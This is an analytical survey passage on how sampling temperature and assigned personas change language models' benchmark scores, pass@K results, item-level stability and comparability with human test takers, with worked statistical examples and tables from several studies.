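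This is good evidence against a large effect on this kind of question, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If a tenth of the questions had changed from complete to incomplete recall or back, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, or larger if related questions tended to change together. Some dependence is likely because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying disagreements. Pan and colleagues accounted for this dependence in their confidence intervals, all of which included zero.

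The result also complicates the explanation based on answer length. The final answers were at most three sentences long, but in the paper's standard set-up the models could reason first, within the same 32,768-token limit that Hochlehnert and colleagues used. The number of tokens alone therefore can't explain how much temperature matters. A more likely factor is how much the outcome depends on a few early choices. A wrong first step can ruin a mathematical solution, whereas a model that has stored two birth dates for the same person can still reach the second after starting with the first.

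### When one correct answer is enough

All these comparisons use average accuracy, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For someone who can check many attempts and needs only one of them to be right, the relevant measure is pass@K. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The score for a whole test is the average of this quantity over the questions. Since p is unknown, evaluators estimate pass@K from a larger set of samples. If C of N samples are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible selections of K samples that contain at least one correct one:

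pass@K = 1 − (N−C choose K) / (N choose K)

Here "N choose K" is the number of ways to pick K samples out of N. Wu and colleagues describe an AIME problem that Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7. Its estimated pass@100 is 18.6%, and its pass@1,024 is 100% because the full set of samples includes the two correct ones. On a test of 30 problems, those two successes add less than 0.01 percentage points to average accuracy but 3.3 percentage points to pass@1,024.

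The best temperature can depend on which of the two measures an evaluator uses. Suppose a test has two questions. The model answers question A correctly with probability 0.30 at a low temperature and 0.10 at a high one. It never answers question B correctly at the low temperature, but does so with probability 0.10 at the high one. The average accuracy of a single attempt is 0.15 at the low temperature and 0.10 at the high one, so an evaluator who looks at averages would choose the low temperature.

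With ten attempts per question, the low temperature almost always solves A (1 − 0.7^10 = 0.972) and never solves B, so the mean pass@10 is 0.486. The high temperature solves each question with probability 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. An even split of five low and five high attempts solves A with probability 0.901 and B with probability 0.410, for a mean of 0.655. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives these means:

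| Attempts per question | All low | All high | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The low temperature scores higher than the high one with up to five attempts and lower with six or more. Its score can never exceed 0.5, because the model can't answer question B correctly at that temperature. With ten attempts, the even split scores slightly higher than the high temperature alone, and two low attempts with eight high ones would score higher still, at 0.679. By a hundred attempts, mixing no longer improves the score.

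Real models show the same reversal. These are the pass@K scores of Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench, from the experiment by Orly and colleagues. The last column gives the best possible allocation of the attempts among all the temperatures tested:

| Attempts per problem | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
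| 64 | 49.5% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Of the temperatures tested, 0.3 gives the best result for a single attempt, but with 512 attempts it scores 23 points lower than a temperature of 1. Average accuracy describes how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer, and pass@K describes how often a search over K attempts with a perfect checker succeeds, so neither result is a better measurement of the model than the other. An evaluator who reports pass@K should also report K and the temperature, because changing either can change which setting or model scores higher.

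Random guessing can also easily inflate pass@K. It reaches a pass@10 of 94% on a question with four options and a pass@16 of 67% on one with 15. These correct guesses are of no practical use, because picking them out would require already knowing the answer. Pass@K makes sense for programs, formal proofs and other answers that a checker can verify without an answer key, but on multiple-choice questions it mostly rewards variety.

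### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

If different questions are easiest at different temperatures, an evaluator might do better by dividing the attempts among several temperatures. Wu and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tests of mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They compared 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6 with 1,024 attempts at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one attempt at temperature 0. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was 7.3 percentage points higher on average with the multiple temperatures.

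Wu and colleagues agree with Renze and Guven that average accuracy hardly depends on temperature, but they argue that the average hides the questions that matter when searching for a correct answer. Most questions are easy at every temperature, and some are impossible at every temperature. Wu and colleagues also describe hard questions that a model solves occasionally at one temperature and never at another. These add almost nothing to the average, but each counts as solved when one correct answer is enough.

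The 7.3-point gain came with about twelve times as many attempts, so it does not isolate the effect of temperature. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a control with Qwen3-4B, using 13,312 attempts per AIME 2025 problem at a single temperature. The extra attempts solved no additional problems, while spreading the attempts over different temperatures raised the score by 6.67 points. In the control, the model did reach the right final answer on problems it had failed before, but AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can reach one by luck. GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind the rare correct answers and rejected the new ones as guesses.

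On a test of 30 problems, 6.67 points is two problems, and the control covers only one model and one test. It is real but thin evidence that a few problems were out of reach at one temperature and solvable at another. The paper's main case study is weaker still. Qwen3-4B solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9, which Wu and colleagues take as an example of a question that needs a particular temperature. But if the chance of success were identical at both temperatures, two successes would still both fall at the same temperature half of the time.

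Guessing may also explain part of the largest single gain. Qwen3-1.7B went from 37% to 55% on Hi-ToM when the attempts covered all temperatures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons, and they had GPT-5 review the reasoning only for the AIME problems. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain falls from 7.3 to 6.6 points, so most of that gain does not depend on Hi-ToM.

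Orly and colleagues made the comparison with equal numbers of attempts. They tested four models on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, at 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They usually drew 1,500 samples per question at each temperature, which let them estimate a curve for each question showing how its chance of success depends on temperature. Almost all the curves either start at a success rate of 1 at temperature 0 and decline, or start at 0, rise to a peak at a higher temperature and then decline.

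The single peak is partly an assumption, because the smooth curve fitted to each question's results can have only one peak, so the fitting would hide a real second peak. Orly and colleagues report seeing no sign of questions with several peaks in the data, and say the few deviations were mostly small enough to be noise. The pass@K figures also rely on the fitted curves, but each point is based on so many samples that the fitting probably makes little difference to them.

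The best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with the number of attempts. In all twelve combinations of model and test, at 16, 256 and 1,024 attempts, the best mix never scored higher than the best single temperature for that number of attempts. This comparison slightly favours the single temperature, because Orly and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to score it, but scored the mix on held-out questions. Even so, any remaining benefit of mixing must be small.

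Suppose a model is most likely to solve two questions at different temperatures, and can't solve either at the other's best temperature. Splitting K attempts evenly gives each question K/2 attempts at its best temperature. A compromise temperature in between gives each question all K attempts, but with a lower chance of success on each. When the chances are small, splitting works better only if the chance at the best temperature is more than twice the chance at the compromise. With 50 attempts and a chance per attempt of 4% at the best temperature and 3% at the compromise, splitting solves each question 64% of the time and the compromise solves it 78% of the time. If the chance at the compromise is only 1%, the compromise solves each question 39% of the time, so splitting is better.

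Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature usually works well across questions of similar difficulty. They counted a temperature as efficient for a question if the chance of success at that temperature was at least half its peak. On Hi-ToM, a single temperature was efficient for at least 83% of the questions at every level of difficulty. The share was smaller for hard mathematics problems, where the lowest share for each model was between a third and two thirds.

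With 100 attempts per question, the choice of temperature mainly affects questions that have around a 1 in 100 chance of being solved on each attempt. A question with a 30% chance is practically certain to be solved at any reasonable temperature, and one with a one-in-a-million chance is almost certain to remain unsolved. The best temperature therefore depends mostly on the number of attempts, K, and less on how much the questions vary in difficulty. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, it rises from 0.3 for one attempt to 1 for 512.

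The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues compared a mix of temperatures with a single untuned temperature that was given far fewer attempts. Orly and colleagues compared a mix with a well-tuned temperature given the same number of attempts, and they excluded questions whose chance of success never reached 1 in 1,000. Some of the hardest questions in the experiment by Wu and colleagues may fall below that threshold, where a mix could still help if the number of attempts is very large. An evaluator who has no data for tuning can reasonably spread attempts evenly across temperatures, since some will always be near the right one. At 256 attempts, the best single temperature beat an even spread by 0.2% to 22%, depending on the model and the test.

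Success at an unusual temperature is weak evidence of a different kind of test taker. If a model solves a question at 1.1 but not at 0.7, it may have found a solution that it can reach but rarely does. This does not show that the model is more able at 1.1, because it will usually do worse on other questions at that temperature.

### The range of ideas

Tests with a single correct answer may understate the effect of temperature, because they leave little room for variety. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) used a task without correct answers. They asked GPT-4o for fitness product ideas in 99 separate sessions of ten ideas each, and gave the same task to 99 people.

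They measured variety by meaning rather than wording. A language model assigned each idea one category for its health goal, one for the psychological need it served and one for its product form. For example, a portable set of dumbbells for holidays counts as strength training, convenience and traditional equipment. The 28 categories allow 810 possible combinations.

| Source of 990 ideas | Categories | Combinations |
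|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature 1 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Humans | 28 | 209 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 added one category and eight combinations, which closed about 7% of the gap in combinations between the model and the human group. At temperature 2, much of the text was too garbled for Deng and colleagues to categorise reliably. They did not report error margins for these totals, so the increase at 1.5 could partly be luck. They tested only one older model and one kind of product, and could not repeat the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it has no temperature setting.

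The small effect makes sense given how temperature works. Suppose a model starts a session by proposing an app 90% of the time and some other product 10% of the time, and a single token decides between them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of other products from 10% to only 19%. It also flattens the probabilities at every other token, including those that only keep the grammar and spelling correct, so the text can become incoherent well before the less likely ideas become common.

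A persona prompt can change which ideas are likely without making the spelling more random. Deng and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and gave each session a different, randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist. The 990 ideas covered 27 categories and 208 combinations, almost exactly as many combinations as the human group produced.

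## Experiments that change the assigned role

A persona prompt adds words as well as a role, so evaluators need control paraphrases to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compares 162 personas with 30 phrases that all mean roughly "helpful assistant".

The personas covered twelve categories, including race, religion, health, education, profession and political ideology. Seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Gemma 2B, answered questions from five datasets. MMLU, TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ (a test of social stereotypes) have correct answers. The other two are a set of attitude questionnaires and a set of tweets that the models rated for racism and offensiveness. Each model answered each question once per persona using greedy decoding,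 so sampling noise has almost no effect on the results.

GPT-4 wrote 29 of the control phrases, and Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) list them all in the journal version. They include "supportive aide", "fruitful facilitator" and "dependable underling". If these phrases mean the same thing, the differences between their scores show how sensitive the model is to wording. The personas' scores must vary more than the control phrases' scores to be evidence that the role has an effect.

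Scores varied more across personas than across control phrases on every model and dataset, and scores with control phrases stayed close to the score without any persona. The largest gap between the best and worst personas was 38.56 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, where "asexual person" scored highest and "person with fascism ideology" scored lowest. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

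Luz de Araujo and Roth plot the spread in accuracy for personas and for controls but do not give a ratio between the two. Comparing the gaps between the best and worst scores would exaggerate the difference, because such gaps tend to grow with the number of phrases. If all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the gap among 162 personas would be about 30% wider on average than the gap among 30 controls. However, the controls may vary more than pure rewordings would, because "dependable underling" is not a neutral synonym for "helpful assistant".

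On the attitude questionnaires, personas significantly changed the answers in 44 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, and the control phrases did so in 35. A significance test therefore cannot replace the control, because a significant change alone does not show that the role had an effect.

Results can also be more sensitive to wording for some roles than for others. Gemma 7B refused to answer 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% of the time as an "african-american person". A control group built around "helpful assistant" wouldn't reveal this difference, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about a particular role should reword that role as well.

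### Expert roles and accuracy

In their prompting guides, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all recommend assigning the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the Wharton School report *Playing Pretend*. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt at temperature 1, and averaging these answers removes most of the sampling noise.

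Basil and colleagues found that no expert role significantly raised any model's score on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, they found nine significant losses and no significant gains for five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles, including by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

The only significant gain on GPQA came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which added 9.8 points (p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues consider this a quirk of the model. It could also be luck, given the dozens of comparisons between roles and models. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but "it matters less today".

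Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar result in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, using a different list of 162 roles (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as "mother" and "friend"). In a 2024 revision, they tested open models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 roles at both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

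An average near zero could still hide useful roles for particular subjects. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all their prompts on MMLU by average accuracy across the seven models. There were 193 prompts: the personas, the controls and an empty prompt. These are the ranks on four groups of subjects, where 1 is best:

| Subjects | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
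| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 23 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 59 | 4 |

The psychologist was the only psychology role, so its average and best ranks are the same. None of the eleven health roles, from surgeon to veterinarian, beat the empty prompt on health questions. The empty prompt also ranked first on MMLU as a whole. An evaluator who tried several expert roles and reported only the best would get more favourable results in law and computer science, but choosing a role after seeing the scores is a form of selection.

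Zheng and colleagues also chose the best role separately for each question. Accuracy rose significantly, but they could not find a reliable way to predict the best role without the answer key. The classifiers they trained for this often did no better than picking a role at random.

The gain from choosing the best role for each question has the same weakness as pass@K on multiple-choice questions. With four options, 162 independent random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, so choosing the best role would raise the score even if the roles only added noise to the model's guesses.

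### Where expert roles help

Some experiments do find gains. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks at temperature 0. They used fixed roles, such as "expert in biology", and expert roles that a language model wrote to suit each question. The tailored roles had three levels of specialisation, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

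Depending on the model and the kind of expert, between 78% and 100% of the tasks showed either a significant gain or no significant change. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues counted both outcomes as success because they argue that a good model should not need a role to do its best. The results look less impressive when only gains count. In one of the best cases, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. With the most specialised experts, Gemma 2 27B improved on 11% of the tasks and got worse on 22%.

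Across all models and tasks, the two more specialised kinds of tailored expert gave significant gains, while the fixed experts did not. But a tailored role also contains a hint about the question. For example, "expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the mathematics the model needs. Testing prompts that name the topic without assigning a role would show how much of the gain comes from the hint.

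*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. Its prompts combined a role with an instruction to reason step by step, and the role raised accuracy across tasks and model sizes. Replacing the word "expert" with "amateur", or leaving it out, lowered accuracy. This comparison is useful because so little of the prompt changes. However, the benefit depended on where the role appeared in the prompt, so a gain found with one layout may not carry over to another.

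The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured MMLU accuracy at 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. A long neutral text might also lower accuracy, so these figures do not show how much of the loss comes from the role.

On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

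Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what a model learned about tone, format and the like when it was trained to follow instructions, but interferes with its recall of facts from earlier training. The loss on MMLU fits this explanation. The MT-Bench results are weaker support, because the test has only ten questions in each category. One model scored 9 on a question about two dice when it had no persona and 1.5 when it had a mathematician persona. That drop alone lowers the model's category average by 0.75 points, more than any of the reported gains or losses.

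Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Every persona raised both models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. An unrelated role can't add expertise, so some other feature of the longer prompt must have helped.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a similar mix of gains and losses in newer models. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on heart failure. Eight models did each task with and without the role. Both versions included the same formatting rules, such as a ban on commas, and a program checked whether the models obeyed them. A language model used checklists to grade the content. These are the changes caused by adding the role, in percentage points, for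 five of the models:

| Model | Obeying format rules | Correctness | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 |

The tasks ran for three to five turns with a simulated user, whose messages depended on the model's earlier answers. Some of the differences may therefore have accumulated as the two conversations diverged. But every model followed the format rules less often with a role, and this result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

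An assigned role can also lower a model's score on ordinary tests, even when its answers are correct, by making it answer in the wrong format. Evaluators usually extract answers with a program that looks for a particular format.

### Roles that lower the score

An evaluator who wants weaker synthetic respondents needs roles that reduce accuracy the way lower ability would. Basil and colleagues tried a layperson, a young child, and "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". On GPQA, o4-mini scored significantly lower in all three roles, and GPT-4o did so as the toddler. Accuracy tended to fall further when the role implied less knowledge.

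When Gemini 2.5 Flash had an expert role from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in 10.56 of 25 trials on average, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. In a table of only right and wrong answers, these refusals would look the same as wrong answers.

Education is a better test of whether a role produces a plausible level of skill, because evaluators can predict the order of the scores. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth, average accuracy on MMLU rose with the persona's education level. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues used six levels, from "uneducated" to "graduate level", and estimated that each step added 0.7 percentage points, or only 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. The tasks included university-level physics and law, on which people with and without a degree would differ by far more. The scores are in roughly the right order, but the model still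 uses almost all of its knowledge when assigned a less educated persona.

Irrelevant details could have larger effects. In the same experiment, some prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green" lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the worst of six colours caused a significant drop on 59% of the tasks. Looking only at the worst of six colours or twelve names makes a drop easier to find, but names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average. Larger models were no more robust to them.

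The best-known losses come from demographic roles. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. The personas differed in race, gender, religion, disability or political affiliation, none of which is a reason to do worse on these tests. Most of the reported results are for GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. Each score is the average of nine runs, three for each of three ways of assigning the persona.

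The physically disabled and religious personas reduced accuracy by more than 35% on average relative to the persona "a human", which is equivalent to a fall from 60% to 39%. On college chemistry, the religious persona reduced it by 69%. Accuracy with "a human" was about the same as with no persona, and the personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person showed no significant overall loss.

When asked directly, GPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disabled people are worse at mathematics. When assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, however, it often declined to answer mathematics questions and gave the disability as the reason. Such refusals made up 58% of this persona's errors. The rest were ordinary reasoning mistakes that mentioned no stereotype, so removing the refusals would still leave a loss in accuracy. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes made little difference.

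The way Gupta and colleagues assigned the personas probably made the losses larger. One of their three instructions was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which can lead the model to guess what the persona can't do. Zheng and colleagues' prompts only named a role, either for the model or for the person it was talking to, and had small effects.

The evidence is also much weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four models. Gupta and colleagues count a persona as biased if it did significantly worse on at least one of the 24 datasets, and 42% of GPT-4-Turbo's personas met that standard. If each dataset had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, 45% of the personas would meet it by chance. Chance can't explain the GPT-3.5 results, because that model's religious and disabled personas did significantly worse on at least 83% of the datasets.

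### One set of roles in 48 settings

All these experiments required choosing how to assign the role and how to ask the question. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li examined how much such choices matter. Their 41 personas were 12 occupations, 27 descriptions of identity or belief, and two baselines ("a human" and no persona). The roughly 5,000 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, from a test of social common sense, and from a test of etiquette in 75 countries.

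The four ways of assigning the role were the role's name alone, "You are" followed by the role, and two of the longer instructions that Gupta and colleagues had used. The four ways of asking the question came from two choices: whether to request the answer alone or an explanation first, and whether to tell the model to consider its persona. With three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), this made 48 settings.

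Guerra-Solano and Li measured instability in three ways, including the accuracy gap, which is the average difference in accuracy between two settings with the same persona.

The second measure concerns the ranking of the personas. In each setting, the most accurate persona has rank 1 and the least accurate has rank 41. For each persona, Guerra-Solano and Li took the standard deviation of its rank across the settings. A change of rank means little when all the personas score almost the same, so they gave more weight to settings in which the personas differed more. The final score is

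ranking instability = (average standard deviation of ranks) × (average spread of accuracy between personas)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the personas' accuracies within one setting.

The third measure compares the questions that a persona answers correctly:

non-overlap = 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one setting)

Suppose a persona gets questions 1 to 4 right in one setting and questions 2 to 5 right in another. The accuracy gap is zero, but only three of the five questions are right in both settings, so the non-overlap is 40%. For a perfectly stable model, all three measures would be zero. The actual results were:

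| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Ranking instability | Non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

The larger models were generally more stable. Guerra-Solano and Li then varied one of the three factors at a time. The wording of the question caused the most instability, and temperature usually caused the least. Results were least stable on mathematics and common-sense questions and most stable on questions about history and culture. The type of persona made little difference; results were about as unstable with occupations as with demographic roles.

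For every model, the best and worst personas changed between a setting chosen as stable and one chosen as unstable. The stable setting used temperature 0, the role's name alone and a request for just the answer. The unstable one used temperature 1, an instruction to adopt the persona's identity and a request to explain the answer with the persona in mind. Since all three factors differed at once, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the change.

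### Chance in the ranking of roles

Guerra-Solano and Li ran each combination of persona and setting once, so at temperatures 0.5 and 1 the differences between settings include sampling noise, which would also appear between two runs of the same setting.

Suppose the variance of repeated answers to the same question averages 0.1. A score on 5,000 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/5,000), or about 0.45 percentage points, and two runs of the same setting differ by about 0.5 points on average. That would be half of the accuracy gap for Qwen2.5 7B but less than a tenth of the gap for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Even the largest possible variance, 0.25, would produce an average difference of only 0.8 points. Chance may matter a good deal for the larger models, but it can't explain the big gaps in the small ones.

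Rankings are more vulnerable to chance variation. If all 41 personas were equally accurate and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, the best would still score about 1 point above the average and the worst about 1 point below. A second run would probably have a different best and worst persona.

Dividing the ranking instability by 11.8 gives a lower limit for the average spread between personas. If the order were completely random in every setting, the standard deviation of each persona's rank would be about 11.8, and the average across personas can't be higher than that. The limit is 1.6 points for Llama 3.2 1B, which is more than chance could produce. It is only 0.4 points for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, so on this measure their rankings may have changed mostly by chance.

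Running each setting several times would answer the question. Comparing only the 16 settings at temperature 0 would also remove most of the noise, but it would not show any effect of temperature.

### Unreadable answers

The largest accuracy gap, for Qwen2.5 1.5B, has a more mundane explanation than a change in what the model knows. Guerra-Solano and Li counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find an option number in it. This happened with 18.9% of this model's answers. They conclude that unreadable answers are too rare to explain the differences in performance, but their own figures suggest otherwise for this model. The last column below is the number of correct answers divided by the number of readable ones:

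| Question wording | Correct | Unreadable | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42% | 24% | 55% |
| Answer only, consider persona | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Explain | 38% | 27% | 53% |
| Explain, consider persona | 45% | 15% | 52% |

Accuracy varies by 11 points between the four wordings, but by only about 3 points among the readable answers. The wording of the role shows the same pattern: accuracy was 47% with the role's name alone and 41% with the instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, but 54% in both cases among readable answers. Counting only readable answers is an approximate correction, because the unreadable ones may have come from harder questions. Still, the prompt seems to affect this model's accuracy mostly by changing whether its answers are in a readable format.

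Qwen2.5 14B gave almost no unreadable answers. Its accuracy was 72–73% when it gave only the answer and 75% when it explained first. Guerra-Solano and Li attribute the difference to larger models benefiting from reasoning in writing. Asking for an explanation gives the model room to work out the answer, so it is a bigger change than a paraphrase. The finding that question wording matters most therefore combines the effects of format and written reasoning, and provides little evidence about harmless rewording.

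They also report that accuracy was usually higher in stable settings than in unstable ones. However, they list the same prompts for both groups, with only the temperature differing, so the comparison can't show whether unstable prompts lower accuracy.

### The number of settings and the size of the models

Non-overlap is a very strict measure, because a single failure in 48 settings removes a question from the shared set. A persona with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently in each setting, would get only 0.9^48, or 0.6%, of the questions right in all 48. Its non-overlap would be 99.4%, even though most people would call it fairly reliable.

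Guessing also inflates this measure, as it does pass@K, because a question counts if any setting gets it right. Llama 3.2 1B's mean accuracy of 35% was not far above guessing, so a non-overlap close to 100% is to be expected.

Adding settings can only raise the non-overlap or leave it unchanged. Guerra-Solano and Li repeated the calculation with fewer settings, and the table compares their results with the imaginary persona that is right 90% of the time:

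| Settings | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Independent 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61% | 44% | 32% | 72% |
| 27 | 73% | 54% | 48% | 94% |
| 48 | 78% | 58% | 53% | 99% |

A rise from 32% to 53% is not slight, although they describe these changes that way. Non-overlap also tends to grow with the number of settings, which makes the comparison between factors a little unfair, since there were three temperatures and four question wordings. If each setting succeeded independently 90% of the time, non-overlap would be 27% for three settings and 34% for four, with the same model. The accuracy gap avoids this problem because it compares two settings at a time.

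The real models do much better than the imaginary one, so they tend to succeed on the same questions in every setting. But Qwen2.5 14B can have answered at most 47% of the questions correctly in all 48 settings, while its mean accuracy was 74%. For a typical persona, it must therefore have answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly in some settings and incorrectly in others. An evaluator who uses such answers to estimate item difficulty could get different results for those questions after changing only the prompt or the temperature.

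The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, and all five are several generations old. Much of the instability in the smallest ones comes from guessing and unreadable answers, which should be rarer in stronger models, but some instability may remain. Basil and colleagues found that roles could greatly change larger models' accuracy on individual questions, in both directions, while barely changing the average. They ran each question 25 times under each prompt, so a large change is much less likely to be chance than with a single run.

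## Comparisons with human test takers

Changing a model's persona or temperature can change which questions it gets right while barely changing its average score. To find out whether these changes resemble differences between people, researchers collect answers to the same questions from human test takers and from models run with different personas and temperatures, then compare the spread of ability and the statistics for each question.

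To compare abilities, researchers usually fit a Rasch model to the human answers, then hold its item difficulties fixed while estimating each synthetic respondent's ability. This puts people and models on the same scale. To compare item statistics, they fit a separate Rasch model to the pool of synthetic responses and check whether its item difficulties match those from the human answers.

Two sets of difficulties can agree in their order but not in their size. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for humans, and two response pools give these estimates:

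| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Correlation with humans | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Pool A | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Pool B | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference. Pool A ranks the items perfectly but makes the easy one look far too easy and the hard one far too hard. Pool B has half the error but gives no useful information about which item is harder. Pool A would work for a developer who only needs to sort items by difficulty, but it would mislead one who needs to know how many students will solve the hardest item.

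### An algebra test for six models

An early comparison of this kind comes from Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*. They took 20 college algebra items that US undergraduates had already answered, with at least 99 students per item, and collected 150 answer sets from each of six models. Each prompt contained all 20 items and assigned no role, so the variation within a model came from repetition alone. The students' abilities have an average of 0:

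| Source | Average ability | Spread of ability (standard deviation) | Correlation with human difficulties | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 2.27 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 2.67 |
| Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | | |

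Every model's estimated abilities were much less spread out than the students'. Even that spread may not reflect differences in ability. Under the Rasch model, an estimate based on 20 items has a standard error of at least 1/√(20 × 0.25), or about 0.45, so one person whose ability never changed would show a spread of about that size over 150 attempts. Some estimation methods pull the results towards the average, which makes the spread somewhat smaller. The 150 answer sets from each model look like repeated attempts by one test taker whose results vary by chance, as you would expect from repeating a prompt.

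The items' order of difficulty was nevertheless similar for GPT-3.5 and the students. The correlation was 0.83, clearly better than chance, but with only 20 items its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.61 to 0.93. GPT-4 had the same average ability as the students but a lower correlation, and Llama 3 was the most able of the six but had almost no correlation. A model's average ability therefore does little to predict whether the items that are hard for students are also hard for the model.

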